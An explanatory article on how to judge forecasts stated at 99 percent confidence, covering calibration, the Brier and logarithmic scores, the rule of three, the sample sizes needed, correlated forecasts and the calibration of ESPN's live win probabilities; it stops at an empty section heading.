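# How reliable are forecasts stated at 99 percent confidence?

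## What a 99 percent forecast claims

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, from 0 to 100 percent, before the forecaster knows the outcome. On 10 June 2026, the San Antonio Spurs led the New York Knicks by 20 points with 9 minutes 33 seconds left in the fourth game of basketball's NBA Finals. At that point, a statistical model run by the sports network ESPN gave the Spurs a 99.6 percent chance of winning, but the Knicks won 107 to 106.

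A forecaster who states 99 percent confidence accepts that about one such forecast in a hundred will be wrong, so a single failure proves very little. *NBA Finals Game 4* (Kram, 2026) reports that ESPN gave the Knicks one chance in 250 in a game they won. If ESPN's model is accurate, teams in that position should win about one game in 250. If they actually win one in 50, the model has a serious fault, but no single game could reveal it. The same holds for the forecasters who gave Hillary Clinton about a 99 percent chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. Checking whether their confidence was justified requires counting the results of many forecasts.

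A near-certain forecast gives a probability of about 99 percent or more, or of about 1 percent or less, since a 99 percent chance that something happens is a 1 percent chance that it doesn't. Gharib (2026), in *Knicks' historic Game 4 comeback*, reported that ESPN gave the Knicks a 0.4 percent chance, which is the same forecast as a 99.6 percent chance for their opponent.

### Calibration and the miss rate

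A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. About 99 in 100 of the events they give a 99 percent chance will happen, as will about 60 in 100 of those they give a 60 percent chance.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses a looser definition, under which forecasts are calibrated on a set of events if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. For example, 100 forecasts at 99 percent and another 100 at 50 percent add up to 149 expected events. If 95 of the first group and 54 of the second occur, the total is exactly 149, but the near-certain forecasts failed five times as often as they should have. To judge 99 percent forecasts, we therefore need the stricter and more common definition, which counts outcomes separately for each stated probability.

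The miss rate is the share of near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. At a stated 99 percent, it should be 1 percent. Overconfidence means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, so the miss rate is higher than claimed. LessWrong's *Calibration*, a wiki entry on an online forum about reasoning, describes a person who is 99 percent confident in every prediction but right 90 percent of the time, which is a miss rate of 10 percent, ten times the claimed rate. A second person, who chooses between two options with 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time, knows less but is perfectly calibrated. Underconfidence is the opposite fault. If a weather office gives a 99 percent chance of dry weather on 1,000 days and it rains on two of them, its miss rate is 0.2 percent, and it could have stated a higher probability.

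Höltgen points out that a calibrated set of forecasts shows how many events will occur but not which ones, so it is a good guide to decisions only when the user has the same stake in each. Someone who relies on a hundred calibrated 99 percent forecasts, and stakes most of their money on the one that fails, can lose that money even though the other 99 are correct.

Analysts usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability and plot one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts give points close to the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points fall below the diagonal for high forecasts and above it for low ones.

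Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for daily rain forecasts at Niamey, the capital of Niger, in the summer of 2016. When the European weather centre's system gave rain a chance between about 17 and 38 percent, it rained on only 12.5 percent of days. They also showed that the ordinary diagram can depend heavily on the number of bins. For another set of forecasts at the same place, switching from 9 bins to 10 or 11 changed the diagram drastically. Their algorithm instead chooses the bins from the data, assuming only that higher forecasts go with higher frequencies. They draw a band around the diagonal to show how far the curve would stray by chance alone if the forecasts were calibrated.

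The ordinary reliability diagram works worst for near-certain forecasts. With ten equal bins, forecasts of 91 percent and 99.9 percent land in the same bin, although the first implies 90 failures in a thousand and the second implies one. Even in a bin of their own, forecasts of 99 percent that come true 95 percent of the time sit only four points off the diagonal, which looks like a small error although they fail five times as often as claimed. It is better to give near-certain forecasts their own bin and report the miss rate directly, though the bin needs hundreds of forecasts before that rate means much.

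### Calibration without skill

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. Suppose it rains on 100 days out of 1,000. One forecaster says 10 percent every day, which is calibrated because it matches the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. Another says 91 percent on 100 of the days, 91 of which turn out wet, and 1 percent on the other 900, 9 of which turn out wet. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to hold a wedding outdoors. The second forecaster's predictions also have more sharpness, the meteorologists' term for how widely forecasts vary. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, aims for forecasts that are as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, and uses the base rate only as a reference.

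Many near-certain forecasts are easy to make. Someone who announces every morning, at 99.9 percent, that no earthquake will destroy the city that day will have an excellent record in most cities. A low miss rate shows that the stated probabilities were about right, but whether the forecaster has any skill depends on how hard the questions were.

Base rates also involve a choice. Höltgen gives the example of Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer. They presumably looked up how often women with a certain genetic mutation get the disease, but other doctors might have used a narrower group or a different one. Even the one-in-twenty chance for each face of a twenty-sided die depends on the assumption that the die is fair. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a method that first simplifies the situation and then turns the simplified version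 into a number.

If that is right, and it seems hard to deny for any forecast that comes from a model, then we need to distinguish the probability the model gives from the probability after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. The gap between the two is often tolerable for a forecast of 60 percent, but at 99.9 percent even a small chance of a bad model can add more risk than the one-in-a-thousand failure rate the model allows for.

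### Odds, and distances near certainty

Differences between probabilities near 100 percent are easier to see as odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 50 percent is 1 to 1, 90 percent is 9 to 1, 99 percent is 99 to 1 and 99.9 percent is 999 to 1. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one percentage point, but it cuts the claimed failures tenfold, from ten in a thousand to one in a thousand.

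Raising a forecast from 99 to 99.9 percent requires evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by about ten. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start, so this evidence would also move someone from 50 percent to about 91. A forecaster who rounds 99 up to 99.9 because the two feel alike is in effect claiming to have that much more evidence.

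The sports blog post *Exploring the Tail Behavior of ESPN's Win Probability Model* describes a 2022 college football game in which ESPN's model gave Oregon a 98.3 percent chance of beating Oregon State, leaving Oregon State 1.7 percent. The blogger, who was watching, thought Oregon State's chance was closer to 3 percent. The odds differ by a factor of 1.79, even though the two figures sound like the same opinion. That is roughly the difference between 35 percent and 50 percent, which would matter in coverage of an election.

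At 100 percent the odds become infinite, and no contrary evidence can change the forecast. Cromwell's rule in statistics is never to state exactly 0 or 100 percent. It is named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scots before the battle of Dunbar to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

### Two ways to score a forecast

People who compare forecasters usually want a single number for accuracy. The most popular is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

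$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which penalises each forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

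The Brier score works well in the rain example. The forecaster who always says 10 percent scores 0.09, and the one who picks out the wet days scores about 0.017. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out the standard way to split the score into three parts. Uncertainty is inherent in the question, and no forecaster can change it. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the cases, and reliability measures how far the stated probabilities stray from the observed frequencies. Both rain forecasters have a perfect reliability term, so the whole difference between them, 0.073, is resolution.

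The trouble begins when the stated probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose the true chance of an event is 95 percent and the forecaster says 99. The expected Brier penalty is

$$0.95 \times (0.01)^2 + 0.05 \times (0.99)^2 = 0.0491$$

against 0.0475 for a forecaster who says 95. The error costs 0.0016. Now suppose the true chance is 50 percent and the forecaster says 54. The cost is again 0.0016. As Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows, the expected cost of an error under the Brier score is the square of the error, whatever the true probability. Four points are four points.

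Under the logarithmic score, saying 99 percent when the true probability is 95 percent adds about 0.041 to the expected penalty. Saying 54 percent when the true probability is 50 percent adds about 0.003, some 13 times less. The table shows a few more cases.

| True chance | Stated chance | Cost in Brier score | Cost in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 95% | 99% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
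| 95% | 99.9% | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 99% | 100% | 0.0001 | infinite |

The fourth row shows a forecaster who says 99.9 percent when the true probability is 99 percent. This forecaster is wrong ten times as often as claimed, but the error adds less than a ten-thousandth of a point to the expected Brier score.

The mathematical reason, according to MacKay, is that the penalty for a small error depends on the square of the error times the curvature of the scoring rule at the true probability. The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The curvature of the logarithmic score is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at 50 percent, about 100 at 99 percent and about 1,000 at 99.9 percent.

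Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks the Brier score should be rejected altogether because it can favor a forecaster who wrongly calls an event impossible. Suppose an event happens one time in ten. The Brier score ranks a forecaster who calls it impossible above one who says 25 percent, although the first is proved wrong whenever the event happens. The example gets worse for rarer events. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero beats a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson admits that the argument rests on intuition. A defender of the Brier score can reply that the true probability would have beaten both forecasts, and that zero is closer to 10 percent than 25 percent is.

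Whether the Brier score or the logarithmic score is better depends on what the forecasts are for. Suppose an insurer sells cover that pays $100 if a favourite loses. If the favourite's true chance of winning is 95 percent and the insurer believes it is 99 percent, the insurer charges $1 for cover worth $5 and loses $4 a policy on average. An insurer who charges $46 for cover worth $50 also loses $4 a policy on average. If the number of policies is fixed, the two mistakes are equally bad, as the Brier score implies. But the first insurer will face five times as many claims as planned, so the first mistake is far more dangerous for anyone who sets reserves by the expected number of claims or bets more heavily the surer they are. Most uses of near-certain forecasts are more like these last two cases. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) makes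 a similar case for the logarithmic score, on the grounds that it responds more to probabilities near 0 and 1 and so suits rare events better.

The logarithmic score also has a drawback, because one wrong forecast at 100 percent makes the average infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts were. MacKay ran football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York and switched them to logarithmic scoring after 2014. Players then put 100 percent on outcomes near the end of a tournament and finished on minus infinity. MacKay considers this fair in at least some settings, since a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome is also out of the game.

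The Brier score, still common in weather forecasting and clinical research, hardly changes when a forecaster is miscalibrated near certainty. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a true chance of 99 percent. A forecaster who says 99 percent every time expects a score of 0.0099, and one who says 100 percent every time expects 0.0100. A single extra miss would add about 0.001, ten times the difference between them. Hoessly lists among the common misconceptions the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration, a belief that is especially unsafe for near-certain forecasts. Easy questions produce a low score almost regardless of whether the forecaster says 99, 99.9 or 100 percent, so a good Brier score is weak evidence about a forecaster's miss rate at 99 percent.

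## How many forecasts it takes to test a 99 percent claim

The direct way to check a 99 percent claim is to count misses, but a forecaster whose 99 percent claims are accurate misses only about once in a hundred forecasts. Almost all the information comes from those few misses, so the check takes a long time.

If a forecaster makes 100 independent forecasts at 99 percent confidence and the true miss rate is 1 percent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. If the true miss rate is 2 percent, the chance is still 13 percent. It falls below 5 percent, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, only when the miss rate reaches about 3 percent. So 100 correct forecasts in a row make a miss rate above 3 percent implausible, but they can't rule out 2 percent.

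### The rule of three

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the general formula for medical trials in which no patient has come to harm. The upper bound $p_u$ is the miss rate at which a clean record of $n$ forecasts would have had a chance of exactly 5 percent:

$$(1 - p_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

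For 100 forecasts, this gives an upper bound of 2.95 percent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n \ln(1-p_u) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small rates, $\ln(1-p_u)$ is close to $-p_u$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report a complication rate of zero, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

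Carter and Woolson also use the formula in reverse to find how many patients a trial needs. Up to 31 percent of patients on a first dose of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients receive cisplatin with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90 percent confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. By the same calculation, also used in failure-free testing of safety systems, a forecaster needs 299 correct forecasts in a row to establish at 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 percent. A claim of 99.9 percent takes 2,995. A forecaster whose true miss rate is exactly 1 percent has only a 5 percent chance of making 299 forecasts without a miss, so forecasters are unlikely to pass unless they are more accurate than they claim.

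The upper bound is a poor best estimate, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for its risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients, and few doctors would expect the new one to be twelve times as risky. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior belief centred on the old agent's risk and estimate the new agent's risk at 0.022 percent, with an upper bound of 0.11 percent.

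Their interest in the problem came from the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her about a 2 percent chance of having the disorder, while using a best estimate of that rate gave about 5 percent. The cautiously high false-positive rate therefore produced a less cautious estimate of her risk. Drug-safety staff face a milder version of the problem, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, because regulators' guidance favours the rule of three for side effects not seen in any trial, which can make them look more common than they are.

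The prior matters just as much when judging forecasters. Someone whose prior belief carries the same weight as seeing one miss in 100 forecasts, and who then sees 100 correct forecasts, should estimate the miss rate at one in 200. A reader who has seen many overconfident forecasters would start with a higher estimate, and it would still be higher after the same 100 forecasts.

### Telling 1 percent from 2 percent

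Most long records contain some misses, and then the question is whether there are too many. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the usual formula for the number of cases needed to tell a claimed rate $p_0$ from a higher rate $p_1$:

$$N \ge \left(\frac{a\,s_0 + b\,s_1}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ measure how widely single results scatter at each rate. The number $a$ depends on the accepted chance of condemning an accurate forecaster, and $b$ on the power, which is the chance of catching an inaccurate one. Both come from the normal distribution. If the accepted chance is 5 percent, $a$ is 1.645, and with power at 80 percent $b$ is 0.842. For a claimed miss rate of 1 percent and a true one of 2 percent,

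$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} + 0.842\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}}{0.01}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.1637 + 0.1179}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 793$$

Among 793 forecasts, an accurate forecaster expects about 8 misses and the overconfident one about 16. A forecaster with 13 or more misses fails the test. The test uses a normal approximation, and an exact calculation shows that an accurate forecaster has 13 or more misses about 6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. NIST gives a correction that adds $1/(p_1-p_0)$ forecasts to the sample, which is 100 in this example.

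For a 99.9 percent claim, the same formula, with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, gives about 8,030 forecasts. At one forecast a day, testing a 99 percent claim would take a little over two years, and testing a 99.9 percent claim would take 22 years. US presidential elections happen every four years, so 793 forecasts of the national winner would take more than 3,000 years. Even much coarser tests take decades, which is why *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) treats checking calibration as a central difficulty.

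| Stated confidence | Straight hits needed to show the claim is met | Forecasts needed to detect a doubled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 150 |
| 99% | 299 | 793 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 8,030 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 80,400 |

Gross overconfidence is much easier to detect. If a forecaster says 99 percent but is wrong 10 percent of the time, 30 independent forecasts are usually enough to reveal it. That forecaster would have two or more misses about 82 percent of the time, compared with less than 4 percent for an accurate forecaster. But a sample this small can't confirm that a forecaster who says 99 percent is right 99 percent of the time.

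Banks estimate a daily loss that they should exceed on only one trading day in 100, and every year regulators compare these estimates with results over 250 days. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gives the error rates for this test in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. If regulators rejected every model whose estimate was exceeded on five or more days, they would reject 10.8 percent of accurate models and accept 43.9 percent of models whose estimates hold on only 98 percent of days. If they raised the cut-off to seven days, they would accept nearly all accurate models, but also 76.4 percent of the 98 percent models.

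The Committee concluded that no single cut-off works, so it set up three zones. Up to four bad days in a year puts a bank in the green zone. Five to nine is amber, where the bank has to hold more capital and supervisors ask for more information, and ten or more is red. A model that is accurate on 98 percent of days reaches the red zone 3 percent of the time. The rule is reasonable for a regulator who can ask questions and look again next year, but one year of data is not enough to reliably tell a 98 percent model from a 99 percent one.

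### Forecasts that fail together

These calculations all assume that forecasts are independent, but forecasts about elections, markets and economies often aren't. Suppose a forecaster calls 100 races at 99 percent in every national election. In one election out of 25, the polls are badly off and 25 of the calls fail. In the other 24, none fails. The long-run miss rate is exactly 1 percent, as claimed, but the forecaster has a 38 percent chance of getting through the first 24 elections without a miss. The rule of three, applied to those 2,400 correct forecasts, would put the miss rate below 0.125 percent, an eighth of its true value.

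It makes sense here to count elections rather than individual forecasts. Twenty-four elections without a miss show only that elections with misses make up less than about 12 percent of the total. If each election with misses had 25 of them, the overall miss rate could be as high as 2.9 percent.

Medical researchers have a general method for this, because patients of the same clinic resemble each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the related ones. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, explain that it lies somewhere between the number of clinics and the number of patients. If all the patients in a clinic were identical, measuring a second one would add nothing. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) runs from about 0, when members of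 a group are no more alike than strangers, to 1, when they are identical. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula for the design effect, the factor by which grouping shrinks a sample with $m$ members per group:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

In the election example the correlation is 0.235, so the design effect is about 24 and the 2,400 forecasts are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3 percent, which agrees with the count by elections. Much weaker correlations also matter when groups are large. Littenberg and MacLean found a median correlation of 0.0185 across 112 characteristics of diabetes patients. With that correlation, the 2,400 forecasts would be equivalent to about 850 independent ones.

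A count of misses can therefore make forecasts look more or less reliable than they are. Novak's blog post *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times*, written after the 2016 US election, compares two models that picked the same favourite in every state and missed the same five. If the states were independent, the five misses would favour FiveThirtyEight's less confident model over the Princeton Election Consortium's by a little more than 3 to 1. But Princeton could reply that its errors were correlated across states. Novak points out that a perfect score wouldn't have proved much either, since a single hidden cause can make a hundred bets win or lose together.

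Contests also reward overconfidence when many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions written in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, many of which depended on who won the presidential election. A careful forecaster would average over both possible winners. One who assumed a winner would do very badly half the time and beat the careful forecaster the other half. With many contestants, the top-ranked forecaster would probably be someone who had guessed right and been too sure. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and varying the dates of both the forecasts and the outcomes, so that one election doesn't decide every test.

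### Many snapshots of one question

Live sports models and prediction markets update constantly, so a single question can produce thousands of forecasts, all settled by the same outcome. If a website gives ten events a 99 percent chance every day for 100 days, and all ten happen, it can advertise 1,000 correct forecasts. If those forecasts were independent, they would put the miss rate below 0.3 percent. But they cover only ten questions, and ten correct answers out of ten are consistent with a miss rate as high as 26 percent.

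Updated forecasts on the same question do add some information, since 99 percent forecasts made early and late in a game test different parts of a model. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023), a paper on American football, puts the effective size of its data between 4,101 games and 229,635 first-down plays. A simulation in *Exploring the Difficulty of Estimating Win Probability* (2024) puts the effective size of such data at about half the number of plays when fitting a model. The safest way to test near-certain forecasts is to take one forecast per question, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. A good rule is to take the first forecast that reaches 99 percent, because a calibrated forecaster should be right at least 99 percent of the time from that point. The last forecast before the result is a bad choice, because almost every question is easy by then.

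### What a bin can hide

A bin labelled "99 percent and over" mixes forecasts whose stated chances of failure can differ a hundredfold, since it also holds forecasts of 99.99 percent. Suppose the bin holds 900 forecasts at 99.9 percent and 100 at 99 percent. One of the 900 fails, as expected, but so do five of the 100. The whole bin has a miss rate of 0.6 percent, below the 1 percent its label allows, even though the forecasts at 99 percent failed five times as often as claimed. The safer forecasts, perhaps about games already won or candidates without opponents, lower the average enough to hide those failures.

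The simplest fix is to add up the stated chances of failure. In this bin they come to $900 \times 0.001 + 100 \times 0.01 = 1.9$ expected misses, against 6 observed. If all the forecasts were calibrated and independent, 6 or more misses would occur only about 1 percent of the time. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison for heavy rainfall. It divides the number of events that happened by the sum of their forecast probabilities and calls the result the occurrence ratio, which is about 3.2 for this bin. A bin of 1,000 forecasts at 99.99 percent with three misses would look excellent, with a miss rate of 0.3 percent, but its ratio is 30 because only 0.1 misses were expected.

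The ratio can also hide errors, because those in opposite directions cancel in the sum, as they do under Höltgen's looser definition of calibration. With enough data, it is better to split the bin at 99.5, 99.9 and 99.99 percent and report the misses in each part, though every split leaves fewer forecasts in each part.

Grouping forecasts into bins can even make a forecaster without skill look better than one with some. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, because 99 of the 100 near-certain "no" forecasts come true. A second forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5 percent to each of the others. This forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10 percent forecasts comes true and none of the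 0.5 percent ones do. The logarithmic score favors the second forecaster, whose total penalty is about 3.2, compared with 5.6 for the first. The 100 forecasts also all concern the same conclave, so they are not 100 independent tests.

### Remembered failures

People mostly remember the near-certain forecasts that failed. ESPN's 99.6 percent forecast of a Spurs win became news because the Knicks won. A collection of such stories has a miss rate near 100 percent, however good the model is. An advertisement listing a tipster's best calls is biased the other way, toward forecasts that came true.

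*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this kind of selection can make the worse forecaster look better. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and some random noise. One forecaster predicts the knowable part exactly, and an "extremist" predicts the same value plus a large constant. Over 10,000 cases, the first forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. But among the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35.

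The public often judges forecasters on just those cases. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people; the scientists were acquitted on appeal. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that forecasters who expect to be questioned only after a catastrophe have a reason to exaggerate the chance of one, because nobody checks their false alarms.

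The remedy, which follows from the analysis by Lerch and colleagues, is to group cases by forecast and never by outcome. For near-certain forecasts, that means listing everything the forecaster put at 99 percent or more before anyone looks at the results.

### Tail calibration, a different problem

Tail calibration, as the term is used in research on extreme events, is easy to confuse with the miss rate of 99 percent forecasts, but it measures something different. Allen and colleagues study forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall. The tail is the part of the distribution above some high threshold, say 15 millimetres. They check whether rain exceeds the threshold as often as the forecasts imply, which the occurrence ratio measures, and whether the amounts above it are as large as the forecasts imply. The second check doesn't apply to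 yes-or-no forecasts, because the event either happens or doesn't, and there is no amount to compare.

The two problems overlap when somebody turns the distribution into a statement such as "a 99.5 percent chance of less than 15 millimetres". A distribution with a good tail can still give poor near-certain forecasts, because the occurrence ratio counts all days, including stormy ones with a 40 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, and mistakes on those days can offset mistakes on quiet ones.

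Ordinary checks miss faults in the tail much as a Brier score misses faults at 99 percent, because common cases dominate the result. The usual check takes the probability each day's forecast gave to rainfall no higher than the amount that fell, and tests whether these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Days of extreme rain are too small a share of the total to affect the result much. Scoring rules can also miss these faults, because Brehmer and Strokorb proved that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true distribution. Allen and colleagues build on that proof and show that combining several scores doesn't solve the problem.

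One test used 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model and gave zero probability to any amount above the wettest run. Two statistical corrections made the forecasts look reliable overall. The one based on the logistic distribution scored about 1 percent better than the one based on a distribution designed for extremes, but it gave far too little probability to heavy rain. The extreme-value version did much better for heavy rain, though it didn't pass every formal test. Those tests treat the forecasts as independent, but neighbouring stations get the same storms, so the tests probably exaggerate the evidence against every method.

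More flexible models don't remove the fault. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of model on British wind speeds, from simple formulas to neural networks that generate whole distributions. None was calibrated for extreme winds. Penalizing tail errors during training improved forecasts of extreme winds but made forecasts of ordinary winds less reliable.

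## Live win probabilities in sports

Sports broadcasters and websites publish many near-certain forecasts, and the outcomes are known within hours. ESPN updates its basketball win probabilities a median of 466 times per game, according to *The Blown Lead Paradox* (Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026), a study of the network's published figures. In the regular seasons from 2018 to 2024, some team reached 99 percent before time ran out in about 92 percent of NBA games and 91 percent of National Football League (NFL) games. Anyone can check the near-certain forecasts from these games, more than 9,000 in total, against undisputed results.

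### How a live model works

A live win-probability model estimates each team's chance of winning from the current state of the game. The main inputs are the score, the time left, which team has the ball and how strong the teams are. Football models also use the ball's position and how many yards the team must gain to keep it. Websites update the estimates after every play.

Models often estimate team strength from the point spread, the margin by which bookmakers expect the favourite to win. *NFL Win Probability* (2021) describes how Brian Burke's early football model, which ESPN now owns, started every game at 50 percent, until Lock and Nettleton added the spread in 2014. ESPN's basketball model uses the network's own team ratings instead.

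The simplest way to turn these inputs into a probability is a formula. *Exploring the Difficulty of Estimating Win Probability* gives one that Stern published for basketball in 1994, which treats the lead as a random walk. If the home team leads by $l$ points after a fraction $t$ of the game, its chance of winning is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{l + (1-t)\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

$\mu$ is the number of points by which the home team is expected to outscore its opponent over a whole game, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of final margins, and $\Phi$ converts the fraction into a probability using the normal distribution. The numerator is the expected final margin, and the denominator is how far the actual final margin is likely to be from it.

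An error in $\sigma$ that hardly matters in a close game can make the leader's estimated chance of losing wrong by a factor of 27 when the forecast is near certain. The Spurs led the Knicks by 20 points with 9 minutes 33 seconds left. If the teams are equally strong, the formula gives the Spurs about a 1 in 390 chance of losing when $\sigma$ is 16 points, and about 1 in 11,000 when it is 12. For a five-point lead at half-time, the same change in $\sigma$ only moves the leader's chance of winning from 67 to 72 percent.

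A second approach divides the game into steps and works backward from the end. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, 2026) does this for Twenty20 cricket, where the side batting second chases a known target with a limited number of balls. Mishra uses past matches to estimate how often the next ball brings each number of runs or a wicket (the loss of a batter). For example, the side might need two runs from the last ball. If batters in this position score two or more 40 percent of the time and exactly one, which ties the match, 35 percent of the time, the side's win probability is 57.5 percent, counting a tie as half a win. The same calculation then gives the win probability for every position with two balls left, then three, and so on back to the start.

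Most analysts of American football now fit a statistical model directly to the results of past games. In basketball, the *NBA Win Probability Calculator* (2013), from Mike Beuoy's site Inpredictable, used every NBA game from the 2004 to 2011 seasons and estimated each win probability mainly from similar situations. The analyst has to decide which games count as similar. Pro-Football-Reference's *The P-F-R Win Probability Model* switches to a separate model for the last five minutes, when a team two points behind needs only a field goal. *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability for National Basketball Association games* (2022) leaves out the playoffs because teams may play differently in them.

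### How often near-certain forecasts fail

*Exploring the Tail Behavior of ESPN's Win Probability Model* tests a blogger's long-held suspicion that ESPN's college football forecasts were too extreme. It includes only situations with more than about five minutes left and a lead of at most 24 points, which removes many of the forecasts that almost no model could get wrong. Teams that ESPN gave less than a 2 percent chance won in 1.02 percent of 3,613 cases, with a 95 percent interval from 0.72 to 1.36 percent. In games between two nationally ranked teams, they won 0.54 percent of the time, but that is one win in 184 cases.

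The result left the blogger less concerned but still suspicious. It rules out gross overconfidence but doesn't show that the forecasts were calibrated, because the comparison uses the top of the band instead of the average chance ESPN stated within it. The forecasts were accurate if that average was 1 percent, but underdogs won twice as often as ESPN claimed if it was 0.5 percent.

Pipping-Gamón and Wyner avoid this problem by taking, for each team in each game, the first forecast that reaches a given threshold with time still on the clock. They then compare the stated chance of losing with the share of teams that lost. The stated chance of losing is lower than the threshold implies because forecasts often jump past the threshold, for example from 98.5 to 99.4 percent on one basket.

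| League and level first reached | Cases | Stated chance of losing | Share that lost | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL, 90% | 1,974 | 7.6% | 8.5% | 0.9 (−0.9 to 2.8) |
| NFL, 95% | 1,842 | 3.3% | 4.6% | 1.3 (−0.2 to 2.9) |
| NFL, 99% | 1,705 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.2) |
| NBA, 90% | 9,371 | 8.8% | 12.5% | 3.7 (2.7 to 4.7) |
| NBA, 95% | 8,663 | 4.2% | 6.5% | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
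| NBA, 99% | 7,660 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.5 (0.1 to 0.9) |

Teams whose live win probability on ESPN reached 99 percent lost 1.6 percent of the time in the NFL and 1.3 percent in the NBA. Those rates are only a little higher than the 1 percent that a 99 percent forecast implies, but ESPN's forecasts for these teams implied that fewer than 1 percent would lose. In the NFL, they lost about 27 times, roughly three times the 8 or 9 losses the forecasts implied. In the NBA, they lost about 100 times, roughly 1.6 times the implied 61. The true NFL ratio could be much smaller because it is based on so few losses. In 62 NBA games, both teams passed 99 percent at some point.

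Pipping-Gamón and Wyner also ran a more conventional check, comparing forecasts with results at 20 fixed points in each game and sorting the forecasts into ten bins each time. Only 8 of 197 NFL bins and 2 of 196 NBA bins were clearly off, nearly all of them late in the game. In each of those bins, the result went the same way every time and the average forecast was just short of certainty, so ESPN was slightly too cautious.

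Noise in the forecasts may explain why the two checks disagree. A forecast that fluctuates around the true probability tends to be too high when it first reaches 99 percent. At a fixed time, the errors in each direction largely cancel. Forecasts of 99 percent therefore miss more often when checked the first time they appear in a game than when checked only at the start of each quarter.

### The loser's highest probability

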